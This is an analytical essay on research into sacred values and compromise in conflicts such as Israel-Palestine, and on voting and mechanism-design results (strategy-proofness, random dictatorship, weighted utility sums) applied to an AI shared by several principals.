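| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
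| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to have no practical value. For example, the settlers' deal already kept all refugees out of Israel, so nothing further would change in practice if Palestinians gave up their claim to return.

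The material benefits made the other participants less hostile to the deals, but they made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. This happened even when the benefit wasn't money. One of the deals shown to the settlers promised Israelis a life of peace and prosperity, free of terrorism, and absolutists reacted worse to it than to the same deal without the promise.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds that a settler would intensely support a violent response by about three quarters. Participants didn't become more confident that the deals would work, so the concessions probably mattered for their own sake.

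The evidence is weaker for violence than for anger. Settlers and refugees predicted how much their own community would support violence, and the average change among settlers was only borderline significant. Ginges and colleagues also measured how strongly people opposed a deal, but someone less furious may still reject it.

### Later tests

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, found the same reaction to material incentives on one issue but not on another. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked most of them about a deal to end Iran's nuclear energy programme, and the rest about the same deal for nuclear weapons. In both versions, Israel would give up its own programme too. Some participants were also told that Iran would receive $40 billion, and others that it would face new sanctions if it refused.

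About one in seven participants held a sacred value in each experiment. Those who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less, and expected more public anger, when it came with money or a threat. Neither changed the responses of those who held nuclear weapons sacred. The contrast between the two issues is uncertain, though, because only 75 people held weapons sacred and a direct test of the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated. Three of the four researchers who published the 2007 experiments worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

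Khalil Shikaki, who also worked on the 2007 experiments, later helped write a poll with less discouraging results. The *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, surveyed 1,270 Palestinians and 900 Israelis in July 2024 about a detailed peace package. It included a demilitarized Palestinian state, a divided Jerusalem and the return of 100,000 refugees to Israel. The package was supported by 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews.

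The pollsters then offered half of each sample extra benefits for their own side. When the package included homes, land and money for Palestinian refugees, 54% of Palestinians said they were more willing to support it and 44% said they were less willing. When it included compensation for Jews who had to leave Arab countries, 56% of Israeli Jews said they were more willing and 44% said they were less willing.

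The poll suggests that material benefits can help a deal overall, even during a war. But it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the published figures don't separate absolutists from everyone else. As in 2007, money could have angered the absolutists while softening everyone else, and absolutists may be less common in the general public than in the groups Ginges and colleagues surveyed. The pollsters also asked people directly whether each benefit changed their minds, which is a weaker test than comparing groups who saw different deals.

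### Refusing to sell and refusing to share

The 2007 definition of a sacred value concerns what people will accept in exchange for it. People with an all-or-nothing preference gain little or nothing until they achieve their aim in full. Someone can hold a sacred value without having an all-or-nothing preference, and vice versa. A farmer who would never sell the family land may still be much happier to keep half of it than none, while a stamp collector who wants only complete sets may happily sell a complete set for cash.

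This remains true even if a sacred value outweighs any amount of money. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, describes sacred values as having "infinite or transcendental meaning" that rules out trade-offs. Suppose a settler would rather have one more acre than any sum of money, but each additional acre matters less to her than the last. The proof for a divisible stock still applies, because it uses only her preferences about land. She would prefer a sure half of the land to a coin toss for all of it, even though she would refuse to sell her half at any price.

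A person who maximizes expected utility could like a deal less when it offers them more, if the payment turns a painful sacrifice into a sale, though Ginges and colleagues call this reaction irrational. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports that supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers found a payment of 10,000 dinars to a bomber's family more acceptable than one of 100,000, and one of a million much less acceptable than either. Interviews suggested that the supporters saw a small payment as help for a family that had lost a relative and perhaps its house, and a large one as a sign that the bomber had acted for money.

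The experiments give little evidence about the value of half the land. In the main settler deal, Israel always gave up 99% of the West Bank, and only the extras varied. Participants counted as absolutists if they said Jews may never give up any part of the Land of Israel. Someone could believe this because losing any part would be as bad as losing everything, or because every part matters.

Earlier research cited by Dehghani and colleagues gives one reason to suspect that some absolutists do have all-or-nothing preferences. In that research, people with sacred values were insensitive to quantity. If a settler reacts to losing 10% of the land almost as she would to losing 90%, a compromise is worth little to her.

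### Thresholds

Suppose a party's utility is 1 if it controls all the land and 0 otherwise. Any split is worth 0 to it, while a fair coin toss for full control is worth 0.5. Two such parties would both prefer the toss to every possible split. The same is true of a lottery at any odds that give both a chance, so even a party with a 1% chance of winning prefers the lottery to a guaranteed 99% of the land.

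A less extreme party needs a certain share and doesn't care about anything beyond it. If Alice needs 40% and Bob needs 55%, they can both have what they need, with 5% left over. Each then gets a utility of 1, twice what they expect from the coin toss. But if their needs add up to more than 100%, as when Alice needs 60% and Bob needs 55%, any split leaves at least one of them with 0, so no split is better for both than the toss.

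With more parties, a random dictatorship can be wasteful even when a full compromise is impossible. If three parties each need 40%, the stock can satisfy only two of them. A draw for total control gives each party a one-third chance of getting what it needs, and the winner takes 60% it has no use for. If they instead draw lots to decide which party to leave out, each party's chance rises to two thirds.

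Some thresholds depend on who gets particular places, not on how much each side gets in total. Under the peace package in the 2024 poll, Israel would have sovereignty over the Western Wall and the Jewish Quarter of Jerusalem's Old City. Palestinians would have sovereignty over the Muslim and Christian quarters and the compound that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif. The deal would satisfy both sides completely if each needed only the sites it received, but both want the compound, and dividing the surrounding land more generously doesn't solve that.

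### Which aims are really all or nothing

Followers of a totalizing ideology want their values to govern everything, but that doesn't determine how much they would value governing only a part. A missionary who wants to convert the whole world, for example, may count every convert as a success. Converting half the world would then be worth about half as much to the missionary as converting all of it, and a guaranteed half would be about as good as a coin toss between all and nothing.

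An aim is more likely to be all or nothing if one exception ruins it, as when someone wants a weapon never to exist anywhere. A demand for safety can also have a threshold. When Atran and Axelrod asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, about a two-state solution on the 1967 borders, his conditions included moving the border enough to put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. Moving it half that far would leave the airport exposed, but moving it far enough would meet this demand without giving Israel everything.

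People claim the whole much more often than they refuse to accept less. In the 2024 poll, 89% of Palestinians and 87% of Israeli Jews said the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean Sea rightfully belonged to their own people. Yet 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews supported a package that would divide it. So at least 23% of Palestinians and 12% of Israeli Jews both claimed the land and accepted its division.

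Knowing which solution people prefer doesn't show how much they value the alternatives. The Geneva Initiative (2026) surveyed Israelis in July and found that 28.6% preferred two states and 24.8% preferred one state in which Palestinians have fewer rights. In the *Swords of Iron Survey* by INSS, an Israeli security institute, 52% of West Bank Palestinians preferred two states and 28% preferred a single Palestinian state without Jews. Someone who most wants the whole land might value two states at 0.9 or at 0, and only the person at 0 has an all-or-nothing preference.

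Leaders' statements are also hard to interpret. The article *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as telling interviewers he would never accept the existence of Israel. He may have meant it, but Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, told Atran and Axelrod that Hamas had no objection in principle to a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders. Hamad wanted Israel to apologize for the events of 1948 before any talks about the right of return.

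Absolute demands can also soften without anyone formally withdrawing them. During the Second World War, the United States insisted on Japan's unconditional surrender, and Japan insisted on preserving its emperor. The Americans then let the emperor keep his title and liberty but still called the surrender unconditional. Atran and Axelrod also describe how Israeli leaders interpreted "The Land" to include Gaza when they wanted to hold it, and later reinterpreted the term to justify leaving.

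A party can have a tactical reason to claim an all-or-nothing preference, since the other side may concede more if it believes the claim. But the tactic can leave both sides worse off. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its share, but both claim to value only the whole. If each believes the other, they will settle for a coin toss with an expected utility of 0.5 for each, when an even split would have given each 0.707.

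Critics of the research on sacred values make a similar charge about money, calling such values "pseudosacred" because people have limited time and resources and must eventually make trade-offs. Atran and Axelrod reply with the example of the Lakota Sioux, who despite their poverty have refused hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills, which the US government took in 1877. Their refusal seems good evidence that money can't replace the hills, but not that getting half of them back would be worthless.

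What people hold sacred can also change. *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) found, across seven studies with 2,785 participants, that people held a value less sacred after seeing someone use it for selfish ends. Whether a strategy achieves anything may matter too. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *PSR findings Palestinian Public Opinion August 2026* (2026) reported that more Palestinians doubted whether armed struggle had achieved anything, and that support for negotiations had risen notably. The pollsters call the shift fragile, and most Palestinians still opposed disarming Hamas before a full Israeli withdrawal from Gaza. Still, people would have had no reason to reconsider if their aims had nothing to do with the chances of success.

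### Trading one sacred value for another

If absolutists find offers of money insulting, the parties can still offer each other something else. Tomasik draws this lesson from the research and concludes that compromise with absolutists needs more than a single common currency.

Suppose two sides each place 60% of their value on getting all the land, with a partial share worth proportionally less, and 40% on having the other side recognize their right to it. A coin toss that gives the winner both and the loser neither is worth 0.5 to each side. An even split of the land without recognition is worth only 0.3, so both sides would prefer the toss. If they also recognize each other's rights, the split is worth 0.7, because both sides can have full recognition even though they have to divide the land.

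The calculation assumes that neither side loses anything by recognizing the other's right. If doing so feels like giving up part of one's own claim, and each side loses more than 0.2 as a result, the coin toss is better again.

The 2024 poll suggests the loss can be large. The pollsters offered pairs of measures, one for each side, to the other half of each sample. The table shows how many opponents of the package became more willing to support it, and how many supporters became less willing.

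| Pair of measures | Palestinians: opponents won over | Palestinians: supporters put off | Israeli Jews: opponents won over | Israeli Jews: supporters put off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides fight incitement, including in textbooks | 22% | 42% | 49% | 11% |
| Palestinians may work in Israel, and Israeli factories may stay in Palestine | 41% | 21% | 26% | 14% |
| Each side recognizes the other's ties to the land or national identity | 16% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
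| Compensation for Palestinian refugees and for Jews from Arab countries | 29% | 36% | 19% | 36% |

Recognition did badly, especially among Palestinians. If we count everyone who didn't support the package as an opponent, adding recognition would have reduced Palestinian support from 34% to about 29% and increased support among Israeli Jews from 25% to about 34%. The more practical exchange of jobs and factories would have raised Palestinian support to 54%. However, the incitement pair, which the pollsters regarded as highly symbolic, was the most effective among Israeli Jews.

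The poll results may differ from the 2007 results partly because of the studies' designs. Ginges and colleagues kept the participants' own concession fixed and tested the effect of adding a gesture from the other side. The pollsters combined a gesture from the other side with a new one from the respondent's own side. Real negotiators would probably have to do the same, so the 2007 results may overstate how easily symbolic exchanges can rescue a deal.

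Leaders seem to treat a symbolic concession as a condition for talks. Atran and Axelrod asked Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, whether he would accept peace without a right of return. He said no, and more emphatically when they added substantial American aid. He said an apology would be important "but only as a beginning", because people had lost houses and land and something had to be done about that.

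In 1951, Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss any amount with West Germany until it publicly expressed contrition for the murder and suffering of Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged the suffering in a speech to parliament. Atran and Axelrod consider the speech half-hearted, since he claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to start a process that led to reparations. The case shows that people who refuse money as the price of a sacred value may later accept it as part of making amends, though one case can't show that the speech was decisive.

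A sacred value can also conflict with another value the same people hold. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) found that non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes when they learned that continued conflict threatened Israeli democracy. Such people might accept a compromise over land to protect democracy, even if they would reject it to get richer.

### Would absolutists prefer a lottery?

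Ginges and colleagues, Dehghani and colleagues, and the pollsters in 2024 never offered participants a lottery, so we can't infer from their results whether people who reject a paid compromise would rather draw lots for everything.

Whether people who reject a division of the land would accept a lottery depends on why they reject the division. A settler who cares only about whether Israel ends up with the whole land should prefer a lottery to any division. But a settler who believes that Jews must never agree to give up the land would break that rule by agreeing to a lottery, because she would be promising to hand over everything if she lost. She might find staking Jerusalem on a coin toss even more offensive than selling it.

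People who support a fight that either side could lose wouldn't necessarily accept a fair lottery, because they may not be weighing the odds. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* (2015), a study of young Israeli Jews, links support for violence more to a sense of meaning and justice than to its expected usefulness, and warns that people may choose violence even when it is unlikely to succeed. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019), which scanned the brains of supporters of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, found less activity in a region linked to deliberate control when they made choices about sacred values.

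A survey could test this by offering the same people a choice between a guaranteed share of the land and a lottery for all of it, then varying the odds and the size of the share. People with all-or-nothing preferences would choose the lottery even at poor odds, while people who follow a rule against giving up land would refuse both options at any odds.

If both principals follow such a rule, a shared AI can't win their consent with either a division or a lottery. They might still agree to keep the AI out of the dispute and let it work on everything else. Neither would have to accept a loss in advance, but both would have to tolerate the current situation.

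## Three options and private preferences: finding out whether a compromise is worth having

When people claim that a compromise is worth nothing to them, the other side often can't tell whether they mean it. *Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) introduces this problem with a couple choosing a restaurant. Suppose Alice likes the Italian restaurant best, then the English one, then the Chinese one, and Bob has the opposite ranking. Each knows the other's ranking but not how much the other likes the English restaurant.

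### When the middle option beats a lottery

Each person's favourite has a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0. The middle option has a utility of t1 for Alice and t2 for Bob. If t1 is 0.7, Alice likes the English restaurant as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the Italian and a 30% chance of the Chinese. Börgers and Postl measure strength of preference with gambles because they want to avoid using money, since spouses and voters rarely pay each other.

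A fair coin toss between the two favourites is worth 0.5 to each person, so both prefer the English restaurant when t1 and t2 are both above 0.5. As with the cake, the compromise beats some lottery for both of them exactly when their utilities from it, t1 and t2, add up to more than 1.

Suppose Alice's value is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4. Bob would rather toss a fair coin than eat at the English restaurant. But the two values add up to more than 1, so both prefer the English restaurant to any lottery that gives Alice between a 60% and a 70% chance of winning. For example, a lottery that gives Alice a 65% chance is worth 0.65 to her and 0.35 to Bob.

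They can also both do better than the fair coin by using a different lottery. If they go to the English restaurant with probability 75% and to Bob's favourite with probability 25%, Alice expects 0.525 and Bob expects 0.55. A mixture like this exists whenever their values for the English restaurant add up to more than 1.

They need to know both values to tell whether the compromise is worth having. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each person. If they always choose the English restaurant, each gets 0.5 on average, the same as from the coin toss. If they choose it only when t1 + t2 is greater than 1, and toss the coin otherwise, each gets about 0.583 on average, so the whole gain comes from knowing when to choose the compromise.

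### Why people misreport

Suppose a shared AI asks Alice and Bob how much they value the English restaurant, and picks it if their numbers add up to more than 1. Otherwise, it picks the favourite of whoever gave the lower number, since that person has more to lose from a compromise. If both are honest, they go to the English restaurant. But if Bob says 0.2, the total falls to 0.9 and he gets his favourite, which is worth 1 to him, while the English restaurant is worth only 0.4. Alice could get her favourite by saying 0.1. Each gains by understating the value of the compromise, and if both do so, the AI never picks it.

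The temptation changes if the AI tosses a fair coin whenever the total is too low. Bob still understates, because he prefers the toss to the English restaurant. Alice now overstates, because she prefers the English restaurant to the toss, even if Bob's true value is only 0.2. The AI can then learn little more from their numbers than whether each of them prefers the English restaurant to the toss.

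The AI could ask that question and choose the English restaurant if both say yes. Nobody has a reason to lie, and if all values are equally likely, the couple get on average three quarters of the possible gain over a coin toss. But the rule misses cases like 0.7 and 0.4, where the English restaurant has a higher total value than the coin toss but one person says no.

### Paying with the chance of one's favourite

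To learn more than a yes or no, the AI has to make people give something up when they report a high value. If they can't use money, they can give up some of their chance of getting their favourite.

Suppose Bob can raise the chance of the English restaurant by 10 percentage points. If all 10 points come from the Italian restaurant, his least favourite, he will accept however little he values the English one. If they all come from the Chinese restaurant, his favourite, he will refuse unless he likes the English one just as much. If he values the English restaurant at 0.4, he will accept losing at most 4 points from the Chinese restaurant, while someone with a value of 0.7 would accept losing up to 7 from their favourite. The AI can learn people's values by varying how many points come from their favourite and seeing which trades they accept.

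Börgers and Postl compare the chance of the middle option to a public good, which everyone enjoys once anyone has paid for it. Each person would like the other to give up some chance of their favourite to make the middle option more likely. Neither can give up more than the whole of that chance.

Because of this limit, the AI can't choose efficiently every time and also keep everyone honest. Suppose it picks the English restaurant whenever t1 + t2 is greater than 1. Otherwise, it tries to give Alice her favourite with probability 1 − t2 and Bob his with probability 1 − t1. Alice compares t1, her value for the English restaurant, with 1 − t2, her chance of the Italian. t1 is larger exactly when t1 + t2 is greater than 1, so she wants what the AI would choose if she were honest. The same is true of Bob.

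The AI can't always keep these promises. If the values are 0.3 and 0.4, Alice needs a 60% chance of her favourite and Bob needs a 70% chance of his, for a total of 130%. Börgers and Postl prove that any fully efficient rule under which people report honestly would have to give them the same probabilities on average. Since these probabilities always add up to more than 100% on average, no such rule exists. The proof assumes that the two values are independent and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

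The impossibility is easier to see if Alice's utility counts for more than Bob's. The efficient rule then never picks Bob's favourite, so he doesn't lose any chance of getting it by exaggerating how much he likes the English restaurant. He will always claim to love the English restaurant because his only alternative is the Italian.

### How good an honest rule can be

Börgers and Postl computed the best honest rule when each person has one of 80 evenly spaced values. With equal weights and all values equally likely, this rule differs from the fully efficient rule only in extreme cases. It rejects the English restaurant when one person values it at less than about 0.08, even if the two people's values add up to more than 1, as with 0.05 and 0.97. The average loss is about 0.015% of total utility. They tried 100 distributions of values, and the loss, which they call "surprisingly small", was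 always below 0.025%.

These percentages make the results look a little better than they are, since even the coin toss provides most of the utility. Measured as a share of the gain over the coin toss, the loss is still only about 0.1%. The table compares several rules when all values are equally likely.

| Rule | When it picks the middle option | Each person's average utility | Share of the possible gain |
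| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin toss | Never | 0.500 | 0% |
| Both must say they prefer the middle option to the toss | Both values are above 0.5 | 0.563 | 75% |
| Best honest rule that nobody would leave for the toss after learning their own value | Values total more than 1.25 | 0.570 | 84% |
| Best honest rule | Values total more than 1, except in extreme cases | 0.583 | 99.9% |
| Efficient choice if everyone knew both values | Values total more than 1 | 0.583 | 100% |

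Comparing the third and fourth rows shows the advantage of committing early. If Alice and Bob can still insist on the coin toss after learning their own values, they lose about a sixth of the possible gain. Principals who share an AI would therefore do better to commit to a rule before they know how much they will like the compromise.

The loss can be much larger when one person counts for more. With all values equally likely, it reaches about 5% of total utility, because the AI must sometimes pick the favourite of the person who counts for less to keep people reporting honestly.

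To use the best honest rule, a designer would also need to know how likely each value is. Under that rule, honesty is each person's best choice only on average, and only if the other person is honest too. *Strategy-Proof Compromises* (Postl, 2011) requires honesty to be best whatever the other person reports. The only efficient rules that meet this requirement are dictatorial. Asking both people whether they prefer the middle option to a coin toss also meets it, but isn't always efficient.

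### Random dictatorship as the price of honesty

Alice and Bob knew each other's rankings, so they could lie only about how strongly they felt. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) considers voters who may have any ranking. Each voter submits a ranked ballot without ties, and a rule uses the ballots to set each option's chance of winning. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ballot.

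A rule for finding compromises can fail this test. Suppose the rule picks an option that both people rank second, and otherwise tosses a coin between their first choices. If Bob values the English restaurant at 0.4, he can falsely rank it last and get the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to him.

Gibbard gives two simple examples of strategy-proof rules. The first, random dictatorship, draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The second draws two options at random and lets the voters choose between them by majority, though both may be worse for everyone than a third option. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules that each either count only one voter's ballot or allow only two fixed options to win.

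Suppose we also require that an option never win if everyone ranks some other option above it. With at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this condition are random dictatorships, which include a single permanent dictator as a special case. So if an AI has only its principals' rankings to go on, and they must never gain by lying about them, a random dictatorship is the only rule that avoids options everyone agrees are worse.

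But the lottery can still be wasteful, as when Alice and Bob both prefer the English restaurant to a coin toss. Gibbard also proves that if a strategy-proof rule never picks a lottery when another would be better for everyone, whatever utilities lie behind the ballots, it must give one person all the power.

Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give an example of how large the waste can be. A thousand voters each have a different favourite, and they all rank the same option second. A random dictatorship never picks that option. If each voter values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and other people's favourites at 0, an equal draw gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001, while the shared second choice would give each of them 0.9.

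Sometimes the ballots alone are enough to show that a lottery is wasteful. In an example from *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, five people each approve or disapprove of four options. An even lottery between two of the options gives four people a 50% chance of something they approve of, and the fifth person no chance. An even lottery between the other two gives all five a 50% chance. The first lottery is therefore wasteful, even though each of the four options is efficient on its own.

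Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that even if voters can report how strongly they feel, a rule must still be a random dictatorship if it always adopts a unanimous favourite and no one can ever gain by lying. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. They also show that other rules become possible if people can't perceive differences in utility below a certain size, but these rules approach random dictatorship as that size shrinks towards zero.

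Alice and Bob can do better because the theorem covers voters who might have any preferences, whereas everyone already knows how these two rank the restaurants. The AI therefore has fewer lies to guard against, and it can toss a coin unless both people say they prefer the English restaurant to the toss. The best honest rules that Börgers and Postl found also rely on a weaker standard of honesty, which requires only that lying not help a person on average.

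### When the outcomes are directions

Chen and Wang study which outcomes are possible under honest reporting when each outcome is a direction of fixed strength, like the weights in their public evaluation index. As in their two-indicator example, two people with perpendicular ideals could meet halfway, and each would get a correlation of 0.707 with their own ideal for certain. A coin toss between the two ideals would give each person an average of 0.5.

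However, both would exaggerate their preferences. Suppose Alice's ideal points north and Bob's points east, and the AI chooses the direction halfway between their reports. If Alice instead reports a direction 60 degrees west of north, the halfway point moves to 15 degrees east of north. The AI's correlation with her ideal rises to 0.966, while its correlation with Bob's falls to 0.259.

Chen and Wang look for rules under which honesty is best for every participant who is risk-neutral or risk-averse, whatever the others report. They also require efficiency, but only in a weak sense that a lottery between two ideals satisfies. A rule that meets both requirements in every disagreement between two camps must always choose one camp's ideal, with chances that don't depend on what the ideals are. Such a rule therefore can't deliver the certain 0.707, even though everyone would prefer it to a fair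 coin toss.

With three camps, the result depends on the number of dimensions, which for the index is the number of independent indicators.

- In two dimensions, honesty forces a random dictatorship with fixed chances as soon as the rule must adopt an ideal that everyone shares.
- In three dimensions, honesty forces it if the rule must also be efficient whenever there are two camps.
- In any number of dimensions, honesty forces it if the rule must also be efficient whenever there are three camps.

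A group of three or more can do better in four or more dimensions if it requires efficiency only for disagreements between two camps. Chen and Wang's rule draws a committee at random, regardless of the reports. The committee has an odd number of members, at least three and fewer than the number of dimensions.

Suppose the index has four indicators, and each of three committee members wants all the weight on a different one of the first three. The rule gives each of those three indicators a weight of 0.5 and gives the fourth either 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The squares of the weights add up to the required total of one, and each member gets a correlation of 0.5 for certain. If the members drew lots for full control, each would get a correlation of 1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, or 0.333 on average. If the rule didn't have to keep members honest about their preferences, each could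 get 0.577.

In general, the rule calculates the weights from an imaginary vote on every possible direction. Each member's reported ideal counts as a vote for that direction or for its opposite, and the rule averages the majority's choices. It then adds a random part, in directions unrelated to any member's reported ideal, to bring the outcome up to full strength.

A member's report affects an imaginary vote only when the others are tied, and an honest report then produces the result the member prefers. Lying also exposes the member to risk, because the random part is unrelated to the ideal they report but may well affect their true one.

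The choice of committee can still expose everyone to risk. Suppose nine people form three camps of three, with ideals at 120 degrees to one another. In about 32% of draws, a committee of three has one member from each camp, and everyone gets a correlation of zero for certain. In the other 68%, at least two members belong to the same camp, and the rule adopts that camp's ideal. A committee of five protects everyone 64% of the time and a committee of seven always does, but they need at least six and eight dimensions respectively.

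Larger populations need many more dimensions for complete protection. For 300 people in three equal camps, the minimum is somewhere between 103 and 202, provided that camps of equal size have equal chances in a contest between two camps. Partial protection requires fewer. By Chen and Wang's formula, 54 dimensions are enough to remove 90% of the harm that risk does in an equal draw, however large the three camps are. If a designer tolerates a small incentive to lie, complete protection is possible in as few as four dimensions, and the incentive it requires roughly halves when a large population doubles.

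### Taking turns to propose sets of options

In all these rules, people report their preferences and the rule turns the reports into a decision. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, instead let two parties reach a compromise by taking turns. The first party proposes a set of options. The second either chooses one of them or rejects the set and proposes another at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

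Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Alice wants a number as close to 0 as possible, and Bob wants one as close to 1 as possible. If Alice proposes only the numbers from 0 to 0.3, Bob can reply with those from 0.7 to 1, and she has to settle for 0.7. If she proposes the numbers from 0 to 0.5, the best he can do is choose 0.5, because the smallest set he can reply with runs from 0.5 to 1, and she would choose 0.5 from it. Proposing a larger range would only let him pick a higher number, so she proposes 0 to 0.5 and he picks 0.5.

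Echenique and Núñez score each option for each party by the share of all options that the party likes no better than that one. Except in some special cases, if both parties play the procedure well, they end up with an option that makes the lower of their two scores as high as possible. An arbitrator can run the procedure without knowing what either party wants.

However, the parties need to know each other's preferences. Alice can choose the right set only if she can predict Bob's reply, so the procedure doesn't solve the restaurant problem, in which neither knows how much the other likes the middle option. The procedure also handles only two parties, and they must agree on how to measure the size of a set. The choice of measure matters because a designer can use it to make the procedure select any efficient option that isn't already someone's favourite.

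The scores also depend only on how each party ranks the options, but when the options are lotteries, these rankings reflect strength of preference. Suppose Alice and Bob use the procedure to choose a lottery over the three restaurants, and both know that her value for the English one is 0.7 and his is 0.4. If the size of a set is measured by its area on a triangular diagram of all possible lotteries, they end up with about an 88% chance of the English restaurant and a 12% chance of Bob's favourite. Alice expects 0.61 and Bob 0.47, so Bob would have done better with a fair coin. Echenique and Núñez suggest a version in which either party can always fall back on the status quo, but leave its analysis to future research.

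## One AI that maximizes a weighted sum of its principals' utilities

Suppose a shared AI already knows how much each principal values every outcome, so lying is no longer a problem. The AI still needs a rule for choosing between outcomes. The best-known proposal is to multiply each principal's utility by a weight, add up the results and pick the outcome with the highest total. With positive weights, that outcome is always efficient (Pareto optimal), but it can leave a principal much worse off than a lottery for control would.

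### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumes that each person maximizes expected utility and that whoever chooses for the group does so too. He also assumes Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two options, the chooser is indifferent as well. Mongin (1994) states the conclusion as

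u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u is the chooser's utility, uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is that person's weight and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which means that the AI's utility from an option can depend only on how much utility each principal expects from it. Each principal values a fair coin toss between options X and Y halfway between X and Y, and so does the AI, because they all maximize expected utility. Other odds work the same way, so when the principals' utilities all move a quarter of the way from one set of values to another, the AI's utility moves a quarter of the way too. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this. The weights could still be negative, but we can rule that out by requiring the AI to prefer whatever all its principals prefer.

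Efficiency is a second reason to add up utilities. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if an AI can also choose between policies at random, every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. So it seems the principals only have to negotiate the weights.

Philosophers have argued about what the theorem means. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what John Broome calls "the standard objection", that the theorem may not support utilitarianism unless its utility numbers are connected to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem against a similar criticism by Sen, arguing that it leads to a weighted utilitarian sum if we can extend a utilitarian ranking of riskless options to lotteries. The designers of a shared AI can avoid much of this debate if they only want to serve the principals'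 preferences, but they still have to choose the weights.

### From a split to a corner

Suppose Alice would have a 60% chance of winning a lottery for the whole stock of resources, and Bob 40%. It seems natural to give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, the AI chooses Alice's share s to maximize

0.6√s + 0.4√(1 − s).

At the best split, moving a little stock from Bob to Alice raises her weighted utility by as much as it lowers his, so 0.6/√s = 0.4/√(1 − s). Squaring both sides gives s/(1 − s) = 2.25, so Alice gets about 69% of the stock and Bob 31%. Their utilities are 0.83 and 0.55, compared with expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 from the lottery, so both prefer the AI's choice.

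If each party's utility instead equals its share, the AI gives everything to Alice. Moving one unit from Bob to Alice always adds 0.6 to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.4, so the AI keeps moving units until Bob has none. An optimum like this, which gives everything to one party, is called a corner solution. Bob gets 0 instead of the 0.4 he would expect from the lottery. The corner solution is still better by the AI's own standard, because its weighted sum is 0.6, while the lottery's is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

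Bob still gets very little if both parties are only slightly risk-averse. If each party gets utility s^k from a share s, with k less than 1, the AI makes the ratio of Alice's share to Bob's equal to (0.6/0.4)^(1/(1 − k)). With k = 0.9, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

| Utility from a share s | Bob's share | Alice's utility (0.6 from the lottery) | Bob's utility (0.4 from the lottery) | Bob's utility from a 60/40 split |
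| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √s | 30.8% | 0.832 | 0.555 | 0.632 |
| s^0.7 | 20.6% | 0.851 | 0.330 | 0.527 |
| s^0.9 | 1.7% | 0.985 | 0.026 | 0.438 |
| s | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Bob does worse than in the lottery once k is above about 0.65. Yet both parties are risk-averse whenever k is below 1, so by the proof for a divisible stock, some split is better for both than the lottery. With k = 0.9, both do better under any split that gives Alice between 56.7% and 63.9%. The AI chooses none of these splits because it maximizes the total, and taking more from Bob raises the total.

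So an efficient outcome need not dominate the lottery. Efficiency only means that no change would help one party without hurting the other, which is true even of giving Alice everything. Critch similarly notes that if two nations share an AI, a policy of maximizing one nation's utility and ignoring the other's is efficient, but nobody would expect both nations to agree to it.

### Weights and units

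The problem in the corner cases comes from using each party's chance of winning as its weight. Different weights would make the same AI choose a split that both parties like, but those weights have to be very precise when utilities are nearly linear.

| Utility from a share s | Alice's weights that make both parties prefer the result to the 60/40 lottery |
| --- | --- |
| √s | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| s^0.9 | 0.507 to 0.514 |
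| s^0.99 | 0.50098 to 0.50105 |

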